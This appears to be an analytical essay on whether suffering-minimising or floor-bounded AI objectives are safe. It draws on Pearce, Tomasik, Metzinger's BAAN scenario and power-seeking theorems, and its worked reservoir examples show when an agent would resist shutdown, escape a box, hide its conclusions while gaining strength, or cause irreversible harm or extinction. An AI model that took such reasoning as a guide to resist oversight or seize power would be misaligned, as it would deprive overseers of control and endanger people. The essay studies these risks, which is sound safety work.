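Emptying the Earth would not help anyone suffering elsewhere. For this reason, the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, has proposed "cosmic rescue missions". In HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics of his project, he argues that ending suffering here would fulfil our responsibilities if Earth had the only sentient life within reach, but that if animals on other planets suffer and cannot help themselves, we would have a duty to help them too.

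The missions would use self-reproducing robotic probes, which researchers have usually considered for exploring or settling the galaxy. Pearce would use them to redesign alien ecosystems and genomes to end suffering there. He thinks alien pain is plausible, partly because early life probably needs carbon and liquid water. Pleasure and pain are also an efficient way to steer an animal with a nervous system, so they could have evolved more than once. He admits that life on Earth may have begun through a very unlikely chain of events, and that crossing even one galaxy would take millions of years.

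A correspondent, Tom Murcko, objected that if millions of intelligent species exist, some are probably far ahead of us. They would do the job better than we could if they shared our goals, and would probably overrule us if they didn't. Pearce replied that astronomers have found no sign of such civilisations and concluded, tentatively, "It's up to us." There could still be alien animals to rescue, since present technology couldn't detect them.

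Tomasik (2011) has the opposite worry, that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* puts the chance of this at about 70 per cent, leaving aside bargains between people with different values. We know that Earth's animals can suffer, but we don't know whether there are alien animals to save. More planets could probably support life than already do, and small capsules that start life would be easier to send than probes that improve it. Some people also want to spread life for its own sake.

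His strongest argument is that living things on a planet capture only a tiny fraction of their star's light, so a civilisation that harnessed much more of it could run vastly more minds than biology ever supported. Unless suffering was extremely rare among those minds, total suffering would rise, even if the settlers also rescued every wild animal they found.

Tomasik also asks whether humans should settle space to forestall aliens who would do it less humanely. Suppose that settlement guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and settlement by aliens causes 1. If human values were certain to guide our settlement, going first would reduce expected suffering whenever the chance of aliens coming later is above 50 per cent. But humans might lose control to competitive pressures or a rogue AI, and their settlement might then be as bad as the aliens'. If there is a 50 per cent chance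 of that, human settlement causes 0.75 units on average, and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Tomasik finds a chance that high hard to defend, but he chose the inputs for illustration and says that other numbers could reverse the result.

### Reasons for a minimiser to survive and expand

Pearce and Tomasik disagree about what humanity would do in space. An agent that cared only about minimising suffering would have less reason to apply Tomasik's worry to its own expansion, because it would run as few suffering minds as it could. If its expansion caused only 0.01 units of suffering, Tomasik's comparison would favour expanding whenever the chance of the aliens coming was above 1 per cent. The agent would have even more reason to get there first if it expected others to behave worse.

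Such an agent would also have reason to survive. If it disappeared, people and machines that cared less about suffering would control the future, and there might be nobody left to carry out a rescue. It would also need knowledge of what suffers. Tomasik gives a chance of perhaps 10 per cent that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in ordinary physical processes across much of the multiverse. An agent that took this possibility seriously could not assume that nothing on a lifeless planet could add to Q.

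Bostrom lists survival, better reasoning, new technology and resources as means that are useful for many goals. An agent that minimises suffering may pursue them even though its utility has a ceiling, because suffering could exist in so many places. This depends on the scope of Q. An agent told to reduce pain in one hospital ward would gain nothing by searching other galaxies. An agent minimising suffering everywhere would have to limit its expansion if its own worker programs could suffer.

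Tomasik argues that an AI that seized control to make paperclips could still cause suffering. Although paperclips don't feel anything and displacing wild animals might reduce suffering, a generally intelligent AI would also run experiments and need many possibly sentient workers. He suggests that AIs with minimising goals, such as preventing cancer or death, might cause less suffering than an AI with humane values, though he doesn't explain why. If those goals covered every place where cancer or death could occur, the AIs would have the same reasons to explore and expand.

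### Cooperation and the problem of overwhelming power

A suffering reducer who wanted to stop the settlement of space would have to defeat the people who want it. Tomasik expects most of the world's power to go to the developers of new technology, who will tend to favour expansion. He would therefore offer to accept space settlement if they take more precautions against suffering. Opposing settlement has a tiny chance of complete success, whereas a bargain has a better chance of achieving a substantial part of what he wants. The bargain would also help if he turned out to be wrong and settlement reduced suffering overall.

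Tomasik supports this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never exploited the other player first. Tomasik also worries that, just as a few violent activists have damaged the animal movement's reputation, the phrase "suffering reducers" could come to provoke the same hostility.

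The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* applies this reasoning even where negative utilitarians' goals conflict with other people's. It suggests that shelters built to help humanity survive a catastrophe might increase suffering, because the society that emerged could be less humane. Yet it advises negative utilitarians to explain this risk without hostile opposition, or to negotiate a deal in which both sides work on something else. It also concedes that naive followers might try to destroy the world anyway, and says that advocates should promote the theory only in a form that includes cooperation.

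An obvious objection is that these considerations apply only to an agent with limited power. An agent with overwhelming power would not need allies, and nobody could punish it for breaking a bargain. It could make failure unlikely and stay to prevent life from evolving again. We also couldn't count on it being disposed against killing, since Knutsson's point about dictators applies to it too.

Suffering elsewhere in the universe would still give a powerful agent reason not to destroy itself, but not necessarily reason to spare anyone else. Humans matter to Pearce's argument because they are the only ones who might carry out the rescue. An agent that could do this better could remove life from Earth and send the probes itself. One reply in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) is that even a strict minimiser can oppose a person's death when that person's life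 reduces the suffering of others. This reply has a similar difficulty, because few people would be safe on those grounds from an agent that could replace everything they do.

Greater power would also make gentler solutions possible, such as altering people so that they no longer suffer. A strict minimiser would rate that outcome as equal to an empty world. But if the alterations took a century and the painless weapon took a second, it would choose the weapon, because people would keep suffering during the century.

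Knutsson describes an argument for restraint that might apply even to a powerful agent. According to some theories of decision-making, agents should treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. In a large enough universe, many such agents may face comparable choices but hold different values. An agent that destroys a world for its own goal should then expect more of the others to do things it would hate. This argument is speculative. It depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and the other agents must be similar enough for one agent's choice to be evidence about theirs. They must also have different goals, because an agent that minimises suffering would welcome the destruction of worlds by others that shared its goal.

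Rights give firmer protection because they still apply when an agent becomes powerful. According to Socrethics, a website on ethics, philosophers who recognise a "totalitarian potential" in negative utilitarianism add human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world. However, an agent that respects such rights no longer purely minimises suffering.

### Metzinger's benevolent AI

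Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes an agent that acquires this goal by studying ours. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and its supporters usually ask people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. The scenario runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence surpasses humans in every field, including moral reasoning, and people recognise its authority.
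2. It is benevolent and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it.
3. It discovers that sentient beings on Earth suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
4. It finds that suffering is not the mirror image of happiness, because suffering involves an urgent need for change and a loss of control. It concludes that our own values implicitly rank reducing suffering above increasing joy.
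5. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It therefore concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet. Humans can't accept this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to stay alive.

The AI then "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't say what this involves, though he later imagines the AI trying to persuade us to end our existence peacefully. He doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is, and offers it as a tool for thinking about AI and our own values.

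The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which Metzinger admits may be false. It could also become false if meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology improved our lives, perhaps with the AI's help. Sotala and Gloor mention research in which people living in slums reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect, although satisfaction may not be a good measure of suffering. Metzinger discounts such reports in advance, because part of his premise is that we can't perceive how badly our lives go. Humans would struggle to check the AI's answer if their own testimony counted for so little.

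The fourth premise is also too weak to support the scenario. Most people would help someone in agony before making a contented person happier, but that doesn't mean no amount of happiness could make a life worth starting. Metzinger leaves open whether the AI would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority. If the priority were relative, the AI's verdict would depend on how much happiness the future contained.

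Gloor's main objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* is to the scenario's first two premises. He agrees that existence bias has merit as a concept, but doubts that there is one correct way to tell a machine to work out human ethics. An AI that inferred our values from our choices would treat our wish to live as one of those values rather than a bias. An AI that asked what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent would have to settle conflicts between our values, which can be done in many ways. The creators' choice of method could therefore determine whether the AI became an anti-natalist. Gloor adds that the scenario considers only suffering and happiness, and leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

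This is a serious objection to calling the AI's conclusion a discovery about our values. Gloor suggests that we might accept the conclusion if the AI could persuade us by honest argument alone. Metzinger assumes, as his sixth premise, that it couldn't persuade most of us. Gloor would prefer a cooperative project to build an AI that helps everyone understand their own goals and then pursues a compromise between them. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism, but would allow an AI to abolish suffering by changing us or our descendants if the details were widely acceptable.

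The peaceful remedy also falls short of the AI's conclusion, because it would not end the suffering of wild animals. Metzinger says that they would continue to suffer even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". The same would be true if every human stopped having children, and by Tomasik's reasoning the animals' suffering would probably increase. While wild animals remained, the AI's goal would give it a reason to keep existing, even though Metzinger's AI has no bias towards its own existence and would accept its own end if it saw good reason to.

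Metzinger predicts that humans would immediately declare war on any AI that reached this conclusion. A minimiser that expected this, and was still weak enough to lose, would have a reason to keep its conclusion secret while it became stronger.

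## Why reaching zero does not end the search for resources

An agent with a floor-bounded objective has nothing left to gain if it knows that Q is zero and will stay there. But agents rarely know either of these things. They compare plans by their expected, or average, Q, which stays above zero as long as there is some chance that contaminant is still in the reservoir or will enter it later. Extra resources can often lower that chance.

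### Counting the paperclips again

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Suppose it makes them and counts them correctly. It still can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or be relying on a false memory. It can reduce the chance that it has failed by counting again, or by building better sensors and more computers to check the count. Since it has no other goal, it has no reason to stop.

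*Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of ten paperclips instead. It describes the outcome with Bostrom's term "infrastructure profusion", meaning that the AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at our expense.

The goal of having exactly one million paperclips is floor-bounded. Let Q be 1 if the number of paperclips is wrong and 0 if it is right. Expected Q is then the probability that the number is wrong, which can keep getting closer to zero without reaching it. Recounting lowers this probability only if the AI can correct a mistake it finds, for example by making one more paperclip after counting 999,999.

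Soares gives a similar example in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, based on the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so it prefers a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9 per cent chance. The human also gets 1 for a full cauldron, but loses 10 if the workshop floods and a million if someone dies. The improvement is worth 0.0009 to both of them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood would more than cancel out that gain for the human, but the broom would accept a guaranteed flood to get it.

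The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, objects that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He is right that being clever is different from wanting to dominate people, but the AI in Bostrom's example has no such wish and takes resources because they make an error slightly less likely.

### When another unit is worth having

Suppose tests show that the reservoir is clean, but the agent still assigns a 1 per cent chance to contamination. Each unit of resources it acquires, such as a laboratory with filters to remove any contaminants it finds, halves the remaining chance. One unit brings it down to 0.5 per cent, two to 0.25 per cent, and n units to (½)ⁿ per cent. The benefit of each extra unit shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so if acquiring units has no drawback, the agent always has a reason to acquire another.

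*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that new options can't lower the best expected utility an agent can achieve if it keeps everything it could do before, on the same terms. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to information. An agent that gets free information can still act as it would have without it, so a free check never leaves it with worse choices.

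Neither result implies that the agent must gain from extra options. If the agent were certain that Q would be zero forever, extra options would be worth nothing to it. Even then, it would only be indifferent to acquiring them, so it might do so anyway.

In reality, acquiring resources has costs and risks. Suppose that acquiring each unit adds a one-in-a-million chance of contaminating the water, perhaps because a delivery lorry could crash into it, and that later units do not reduce this added risk. The table shows the chances of contamination out of a million.

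| Units acquired | Original risk remaining | Risk added by deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,001 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 13 | 14.2 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 14 | 14.6 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 20 | 20.0 |

The thirteenth unit removes 1.2 chances in a million and adds 1, so it is just worth having. The fourteenth would remove only 0.6 and add 1, so the agent stops after 13, even though it is still about 14 chances in a million above the floor. An agent that maximises the probability of clean water would stop at the same point.

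How reassuring this is depends on how much contamination the extra effort would cause, because contamination is all the agent cares about. Most people check the front door once or twice and then leave because they have somewhere to be. The reservoir agent has no other goal to move on to, and the town's money and patience matter to it only if losing them would eventually make the water dirtier.

A more capable agent might also reduce the risk from each delivery. If it made deliveries a thousand times safer, it would acquire 23 units instead of 13. And if each new unit halved the risk from earlier deliveries as well as the original risk, the agent would never stop, because each unit would bring the total risk closer to two in a million without ever reaching it.

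Better knowledge can have the opposite effect. If the agent had started with only a one-in-a-million chance of contamination, the first unit would have removed half of that risk but added a new one-in-a-million risk, so the agent would have left the lorries alone. Greater intelligence could therefore make an agent less inclined to acquire resources, by making it more confident that it has already succeeded, although being confident about today's water gives it little reason to be confident about next year's.

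### Paying once to end a harm for ever

The agent also has to choose what to do about the tannery upstream. It can run the filters indefinitely, which leaves 1 gram of contamination a year. Or it can eliminate the source by demolishing the tannery, which releases 1,000 grams from the ground underneath in the first year and none after that.

With a yearly discount factor of γ, the total contamination under mitigation is

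1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

That comes to 10 grams if γ is 0.9, 100 grams if it is 0.99 and 1,000 grams if it is 0.999. Elimination always counts as 1,000 grams, because all its harm comes at the start. The agent therefore demolishes the tannery if γ is above 0.999. An agent that counts a fixed number of years without discounting demolishes the tannery if that number is above 1,000.

An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.999 is very patient, giving a gram of contamination 693 years from now half the weight of a gram today. If the factor were 0.999 per day instead, it would be only about 0.69 per year, and the filters' total would be about 3 grams. But people who want an AI to care about future generations as much as present ones would set the yearly factor at or near 1, so their agents would be among the most likely to choose elimination.

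This calculation ignores everything the tannery does apart from leaking. Suppose the designers decide that each year of its operation is worth as much as avoiding 2 grams of contamination. Mitigation now scores 2 − 1 = 1 every year, so its total is positive at any discount factor and over any horizon. Elimination scores −1,000, so the agent chooses mitigation however patient it is.

A smaller credit might not be enough. If a year of operation is worth 0.9 grams, mitigation still has a net loss of 0.1 grams a year, and elimination scores better when γ is above 0.9999 or the horizon is above 10,000 years. Once the tannery's yearly value reaches the yearly harm, demolition never scores better. An agent that credits the tannery's operation is no longer purely minimising contamination, and its score can rise above zero. If it gets the same credit for every tannery, it also has a reason to build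 more of them.

A minimiser can choose an action mainly because it is irreversible, since the permanent absence of harm is what makes up for the 1,000 grams. People usually treat irreversibility as a reason for caution. An agent with a fixed objective has less reason to keep its options open, because it doesn't expect to change its mind about what it wants, as people might.

The agent would still wait if waiting reduced Q. Suppose engineers will be able to remove the tannery in ten years and release only 10 grams. Ignoring discounting, running the filters until then and removing the tannery afterwards would cause 20 grams of contamination, far less than 1,000. The agent would therefore wait, then remove the tannery just as permanently. It would keep the tannery permanently only if it found that this would cause less contamination than removing it.

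### The same calculation with an off switch

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a choice with a similar structure. An agent receives a reward r at each time step it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p at each step. The agent can either continue under human control or give up a one-off amount of reward C to make shutdown permanently impossible. The value of the first option is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and the value of the second is γr/(1 − γ) − C.

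With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, carrying on is worth about 50r and breaking free is worth 99r minus the cost, so the agent resists if the cost is below about 49r. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on is worth about 9.2r and breaking free is worth 9r minus the cost, so the agent wouldn't resist even if the cost were zero.

Saklakov's agent earns something by running, whereas the reservoir agent never scores above zero. That doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the water stays perfectly clean while the agent runs the filters, and takes in 1 gram a day for ever after someone switches it off. With the same numbers, applied to days, its expected discounted contamination is

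1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) ≈ 100 − 50 = 50 grams

The agent would accept a single spill of 49 grams to make sure that nobody could ever switch it off, even though the water is clean today and will probably be clean tomorrow. If the water would stay clean without it, the agent wouldn't accept even a one-gram spill to keep running.

The model assumes that an attempt to break free always succeeds, which favours the agent. Suppose instead that failure leads to shutdown the next day, and that the attempt has no other downside. The reservoir agent then needs only about an even chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, because it expects people to switch it off sooner or later anyway. An agent that expects to lose little by cooperating needs much better odds. If the daily chance of shutdown is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the contamination the reservoir agent expects from cooperating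 falls to about 1 gram, and it needs about a 99 per cent chance of success.

### The most a minimiser can gain

A ceiling on utility therefore does offer some protection, especially against gambles that are unlikely to succeed. No plan can reduce expected Q by more than the amount a minimiser currently expects. Suppose the reservoir agent expects 10 grams of contamination if it follows its instructions. Seizing control of the whole river would leave no contamination if it worked and 100 grams if it failed. At a 1 per cent chance of success, the attempt would leave 99 grams on average, so the agent would refuse, and no larger prize could change that decision because zero contamination is already the best possible result.

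An unbounded maximiser could find the same odds attractive. Suppose it will have 1,000 litres of clean water if it cooperates and none if it tries to seize the river and fails. It would take a 1 per cent chance of success if success would bring more than 100,000 litres, about a twenty-fifth of an Olympic swimming pool. It would accept a far smaller chance if success would bring all the water on Earth.

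Let E be the Q the minimiser expects if it makes no attempt, L the Q that follows a failed attempt, and s the chance of success. If success brings Q to zero, the attempt leaves (1 − s)L on average, so the minimiser makes the attempt when s is greater than 1 − E/L. With L at 100 grams, the required chances of success are as follows.

| Expected Q without the attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
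| 0.01 grams | Above 99.99 per cent |
| 10 grams | Above 90 per cent |
| 50 grams | Above 50 per cent |
| 99 grams | Above 1 per cent |

The protection is strongest when the agent has almost reached zero, and it nearly vanishes when the agent expects to end up far from zero. A minimiser that expects 99 grams has little to lose, so it will take risks that look as reckless as the maximiser's. This is a problem for objectives like ending all suffering, because the agent would start very far from zero.

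Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that how likely an AI is to be aggressive depends mainly on how much it expects to get from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. He suggested that developers who can't make AIs reliably safe might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. A minimiser whose quantity is already close to zero fits this description, as long as cooperation keeps the quantity there.

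In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines a young AI that is confined to a box and thinks an escape attempt would have an 80 per cent chance of success. With the reservoir's numbers, a minimiser would try to escape if it expected more than 20 grams of contamination from staying put. Salamon and Shulman proposed making AIs averse to risk. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman contrasted this proposal with methods that require a precise account of what the designers want, which early systems may not have the concepts to express.

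More power weakens this protection because it makes rebellion more likely to succeed. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that its proposal has this limit, since an AI nearly certain of winning would rebel. It replies that the same AI would probably have been less confident earlier in its training, when an apparent opportunity to rebel could have been a test, and that people could have made a deal with it then. A minimiser might also accept a deal at that stage, but only if it expected the deal to result in less Q than rebelling would.

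Researchers have begun trying to train models directly to refuse long shots. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four language models to answer as if they had been given those descriptions. They aimed for an agent that takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

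They then changed the form of the choices, for example by placing a decision within a longer piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. In these tests, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the target option 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average. Qwen models trained on the standard question format did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. On the two Gemma models, the older training methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models became more inclined to favour immediate rewards.

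These results are encouraging, but the choices were hypothetical, and none of the models had a real opportunity to seize power. One of the test questions also shows a drawback of such preferences. A model with $70,000 in the bank must choose between an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000, and it loses all its money if it doesn't win. The target answer is the first option, which is worth about $665,000 less on average. Under the utility curve that Dhoot and colleagues used, losing $70,000 outweighs any prize so heavily that the agent picks the option with the smaller chance of loss.

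### When Q could become vast

The same preference can become dangerous when the possible loss is a catastrophe. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that wants blue paperclips but not red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. A score of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so that chance lowers the AI's expected utility by nearly 5, while no number of blue paperclips could bring its utility above 1.

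Minus Q falls linearly as Q rises and is much less extreme. For an agent that minimises the number of red paperclips, the same chance adds only 0.00002 to expected Q. With this objective, a small probability dominates decisions only if Q could become enormous, as total suffering could.

Sotala and Gloor's figures imply that ten trillion minds could be in agony around a single star. Suppose killing all eight billion people now alive would make each of them suffer as much as one of those minds. A strict minimiser of suffering would still prefer extinction if it removed more than a 0.08 per cent chance of that future. If that future included a thousand such stars, removing a one-in-a-million chance of it would be enough.

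*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges a similar danger, that a risk-averse AI whose only ultimate concern was human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of something even worse. Its main reply is that such an AI would value reducing the damage from a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it. In its example, the AI faces a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe of 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe, which cuts the risk to 10 per cent. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20 per cent but gives the AI a 51 per cent chance of a payment that makes up for 394 of the red paperclips. The AI cooperates because, on its steep utility curve, the partly offset catastrophe is only about 2 per cent as bad as the full one.

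This reply doesn't work for an agent that simply minimises the number of red paperclips. If the payment prevents 394 of the 2,000 red paperclips, cooperation leaves about 360 on average and rebellion leaves 200, so the agent rebels. The payment would have to prevent more than 1,960 for the agent to cooperate. Partial relief is worth much less to this agent because every red paperclip prevented counts equally.

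A better reason to doubt that vast stakes always favour drastic action is that they usually increase the harm from a failed attempt as well as the harm from doing nothing. A failure could leave the future to people who care less about suffering. If both E and L become a trillion times larger, E/L stays the same, so a minimiser that needed a 90 per cent chance of success before still needs 90 per cent.

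Large stakes do make the fixed harm from an attempt irrelevant. Suppose that seizing the river would release 50 grams of contamination even if it succeeded. An agent that expects only 10 grams from cooperating would never do it. If it expected ten trillion grams, the extra 50 would make no noticeable difference. For an agent that minimises suffering everywhere, the deaths of everyone on Earth could likewise be a fixed harm too small to affect its decision. Whether it killed them would then depend on its estimates of how extinction would change the distant future, and humans would have great difficulty checking those estimates.

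Vast stakes also give other people a way to manipulate the agent. Someone could threaten to create a trillion units of Q unless the agent obeys. If the agent believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that they will do so if it refuses, it might accept up to a million extra units of Q to prevent that. It could refuse because giving in would encourage more threats, or because the threat might be a test set by its developers. But it would also have a reason to acquire enough power to stop anyone from carrying out such a threat, even if Q were zero at the time.

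## What the power-seeking theorems imply for minimisers

Each reservoir calculation describes one agent, with numbers chosen for illustration. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that agents with most goals would take resources, avoid shutdown or keep their options open. Some of their theorems explicitly cover agents that minimise. But the theorems leave out some floor-bounded objectives, including the kind that troubles critics of negative utilitarianism.

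### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, with an agent that acts in every region at each time step. Some actions need resources, such as energy or machines, which the agent can gather in one region and use in another. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it puts on the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the sum.

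An agent may take resources from a region even if it is indifferent to what happens there. Suppose that solar panels in the region would eventually return more energy than it took to build them. If the agent can spare that energy for a while, building the panels does not worsen its results elsewhere, so at least one of its best plans includes taking resources from the region. If the extra energy would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every one of its best plans includes taking some.

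Neither result requires utility to be unlimited, but the stronger one applies only if a better outcome is possible. A minimiser that can already bring Q to zero cannot achieve a better outcome, so taking the region's resources and leaving them alone are both among its best plans.

In the paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, every region contains the same number of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or X. Burning a 1 or a 0 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and may give some regions more weight than others. Because the total number of bits is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the number of bits that are not 1, so the agent has a floor-bounded objective.

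The floor protects the humans only when the agent has little left to do. Suppose the humans live in a region of 100 unburned bits to which the agent is indifferent. If the other regions contain 30 zeros and are otherwise full of 1s, the agent must burn 30 of the humans' bits to bring Q to zero, and it has no use for the other 70. If the other regions contain 100 or more zeros, every best plan burns at least 99 of the humans' bits.

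Changing Q slightly, so that it counts only the zeros, gives a very different result. The agent can then burn each zero in place, which takes no energy and leaves an X that Q ignores. It needs nothing from the humans' region, so the humans would be safe from it if it were indifferent to what happens there. If it also cares about that region, it will burn every zero there too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their result to agents that care slightly about a region. Such an agent still takes the region's resources if using them improves things elsewhere by more than it could lose in the region. For a minimiser, that improvement can't exceed the Q that would otherwise remain elsewhere. If only 3 grams of contaminant would remain there, the theorem doesn't apply to an agent for which disturbing the region could be at least as bad as 3 more grams.

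They use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They point out that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other living matter hold about 100 million joules. Plentiful energy in space gives an agent no reason to ignore this energy, unless collecting it would use more resources than it yields. They also accept that an agent might trade with people, but only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

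This is a good reply for an agent that can always use more energy, but one that has nearly finished its task could well find that more energy isn't worth collecting. The reservoir agent similarly stopped after 13 units because each delivery carried a risk. On the other hand, the model assumes that the agent knows exactly where every plan will lead, so it leaves out doubt about whether Q is really zero. That doubt was the reservoir agent's main reason for acquiring anything.

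### Measuring how powerful a state is

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does not rely on a list of resources. It uses the same kind of model as the reservoir example, with a finite number of states. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy does better.

They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take a range of reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent could do from that state under each one, and average the results:

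POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward an agent starting in s could collect. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the rest of the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down permanently stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine such states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

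Capping rewards at zero does not change the order of these states. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0, as they would for a minimiser whose Q never exceeds 1, every POWER value drops by 1. Shutdown then has a POWER of −1/2, the choice of two states has −1/3 and the choice of nine has −1/10.

### Why most permutations favour open options

The ranking of states by power depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all give a high reward to shutdown and none to any other state, shutdown ranks as the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues address this by considering what happens when the same rewards are swapped between states.

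Suppose an agent is at a fork in a corridor. Going left shuts it down permanently, and going right leads to two rooms, either of which it can stay in for ever. If shutdown has a reward of 3 and the rooms have rewards of 2 and 1, the agent goes left. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room makes it go right. The same swap turns every reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. The functions that favour going left therefore can't outnumber those that favour going right.

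This result applies to a more complicated fork if the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side, so that, after swapping the labels of some states, the agent could do anything on the right that it could do on the left. The result then holds at every discount factor, but few real environments contain such an exact copy. The conditions are easier to meet for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Under most permutations, such an agent doesn't settle permanently in a given state if there are several others where it could settle instead. Permanent shutdown is one such state, and since the agent can't leave it, it has to avoid shutdown altogether to settle anywhere else.

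This argument doesn't depend on whether the rewards have a maximum. A permutation only moves the rewards around, so if the highest reward was zero before, it is zero afterwards. Turner and colleagues assume bounded rewards when they discuss POWER, but only so that the average exists. Their results about which actions are optimal hold for any set of rewards.

This is a problem for the argument that floor-bounded objectives are safe, which assumes that maximisers are dangerous because they can always gain more. An agent at the fork with rewards of 0, −1 and −2 has a best outcome that it can stay in for ever, but it still avoids shutdown under four of the six permutations of those rewards.

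However, the theorems cover only shutdown and keeping options open, which is less than their reputation might suggest. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In some environments, gaining POWER is also suboptimal under most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that benefit enormously from a state can give it a high score even if most goals are better served elsewhere.

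### Pac-Man with a ghost and two fruits

The original theorems are about optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to agents that choose in other ways, including ones that minimise utility. Its example is a simplified version of Pac-Man in which the character can end up in one of three ways: killed by a ghost, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

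| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Death | Apple | 50 per cent |
| 10, 0, 5 | Death | Cherry | 50 per cent |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | Apple | 50 per cent |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | Cherry | 50 per cent |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Death | 100 per cent |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | Death | 100 per cent |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive and each outcome has the highest utility in two cases and the lowest in two.

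The satisficer in the table picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3. In four of the six cases, death and one fruit both pass, so it has an even chance of survival. In the other two, only the fruits pass, so it is certain to survive. Survival is therefore strictly more likely than death in only two of the six cases. The paper's summary puts this share at two-thirds for every type of agent, but for the satisficer, two-thirds is the average chance of survival over all six cases.

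A change of utilities can redirect all of these agents. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions "retargetable" from death to survival if, whenever it leads to death, some reassignment of the utilities would make it lead to survival instead. If n separate reassignments do this, at least n times as many permutations favour survival as favour death. They prove that this covers every agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, such as one that usually picks the best option but sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that chose death whatever the utilities were would not be retargetable.

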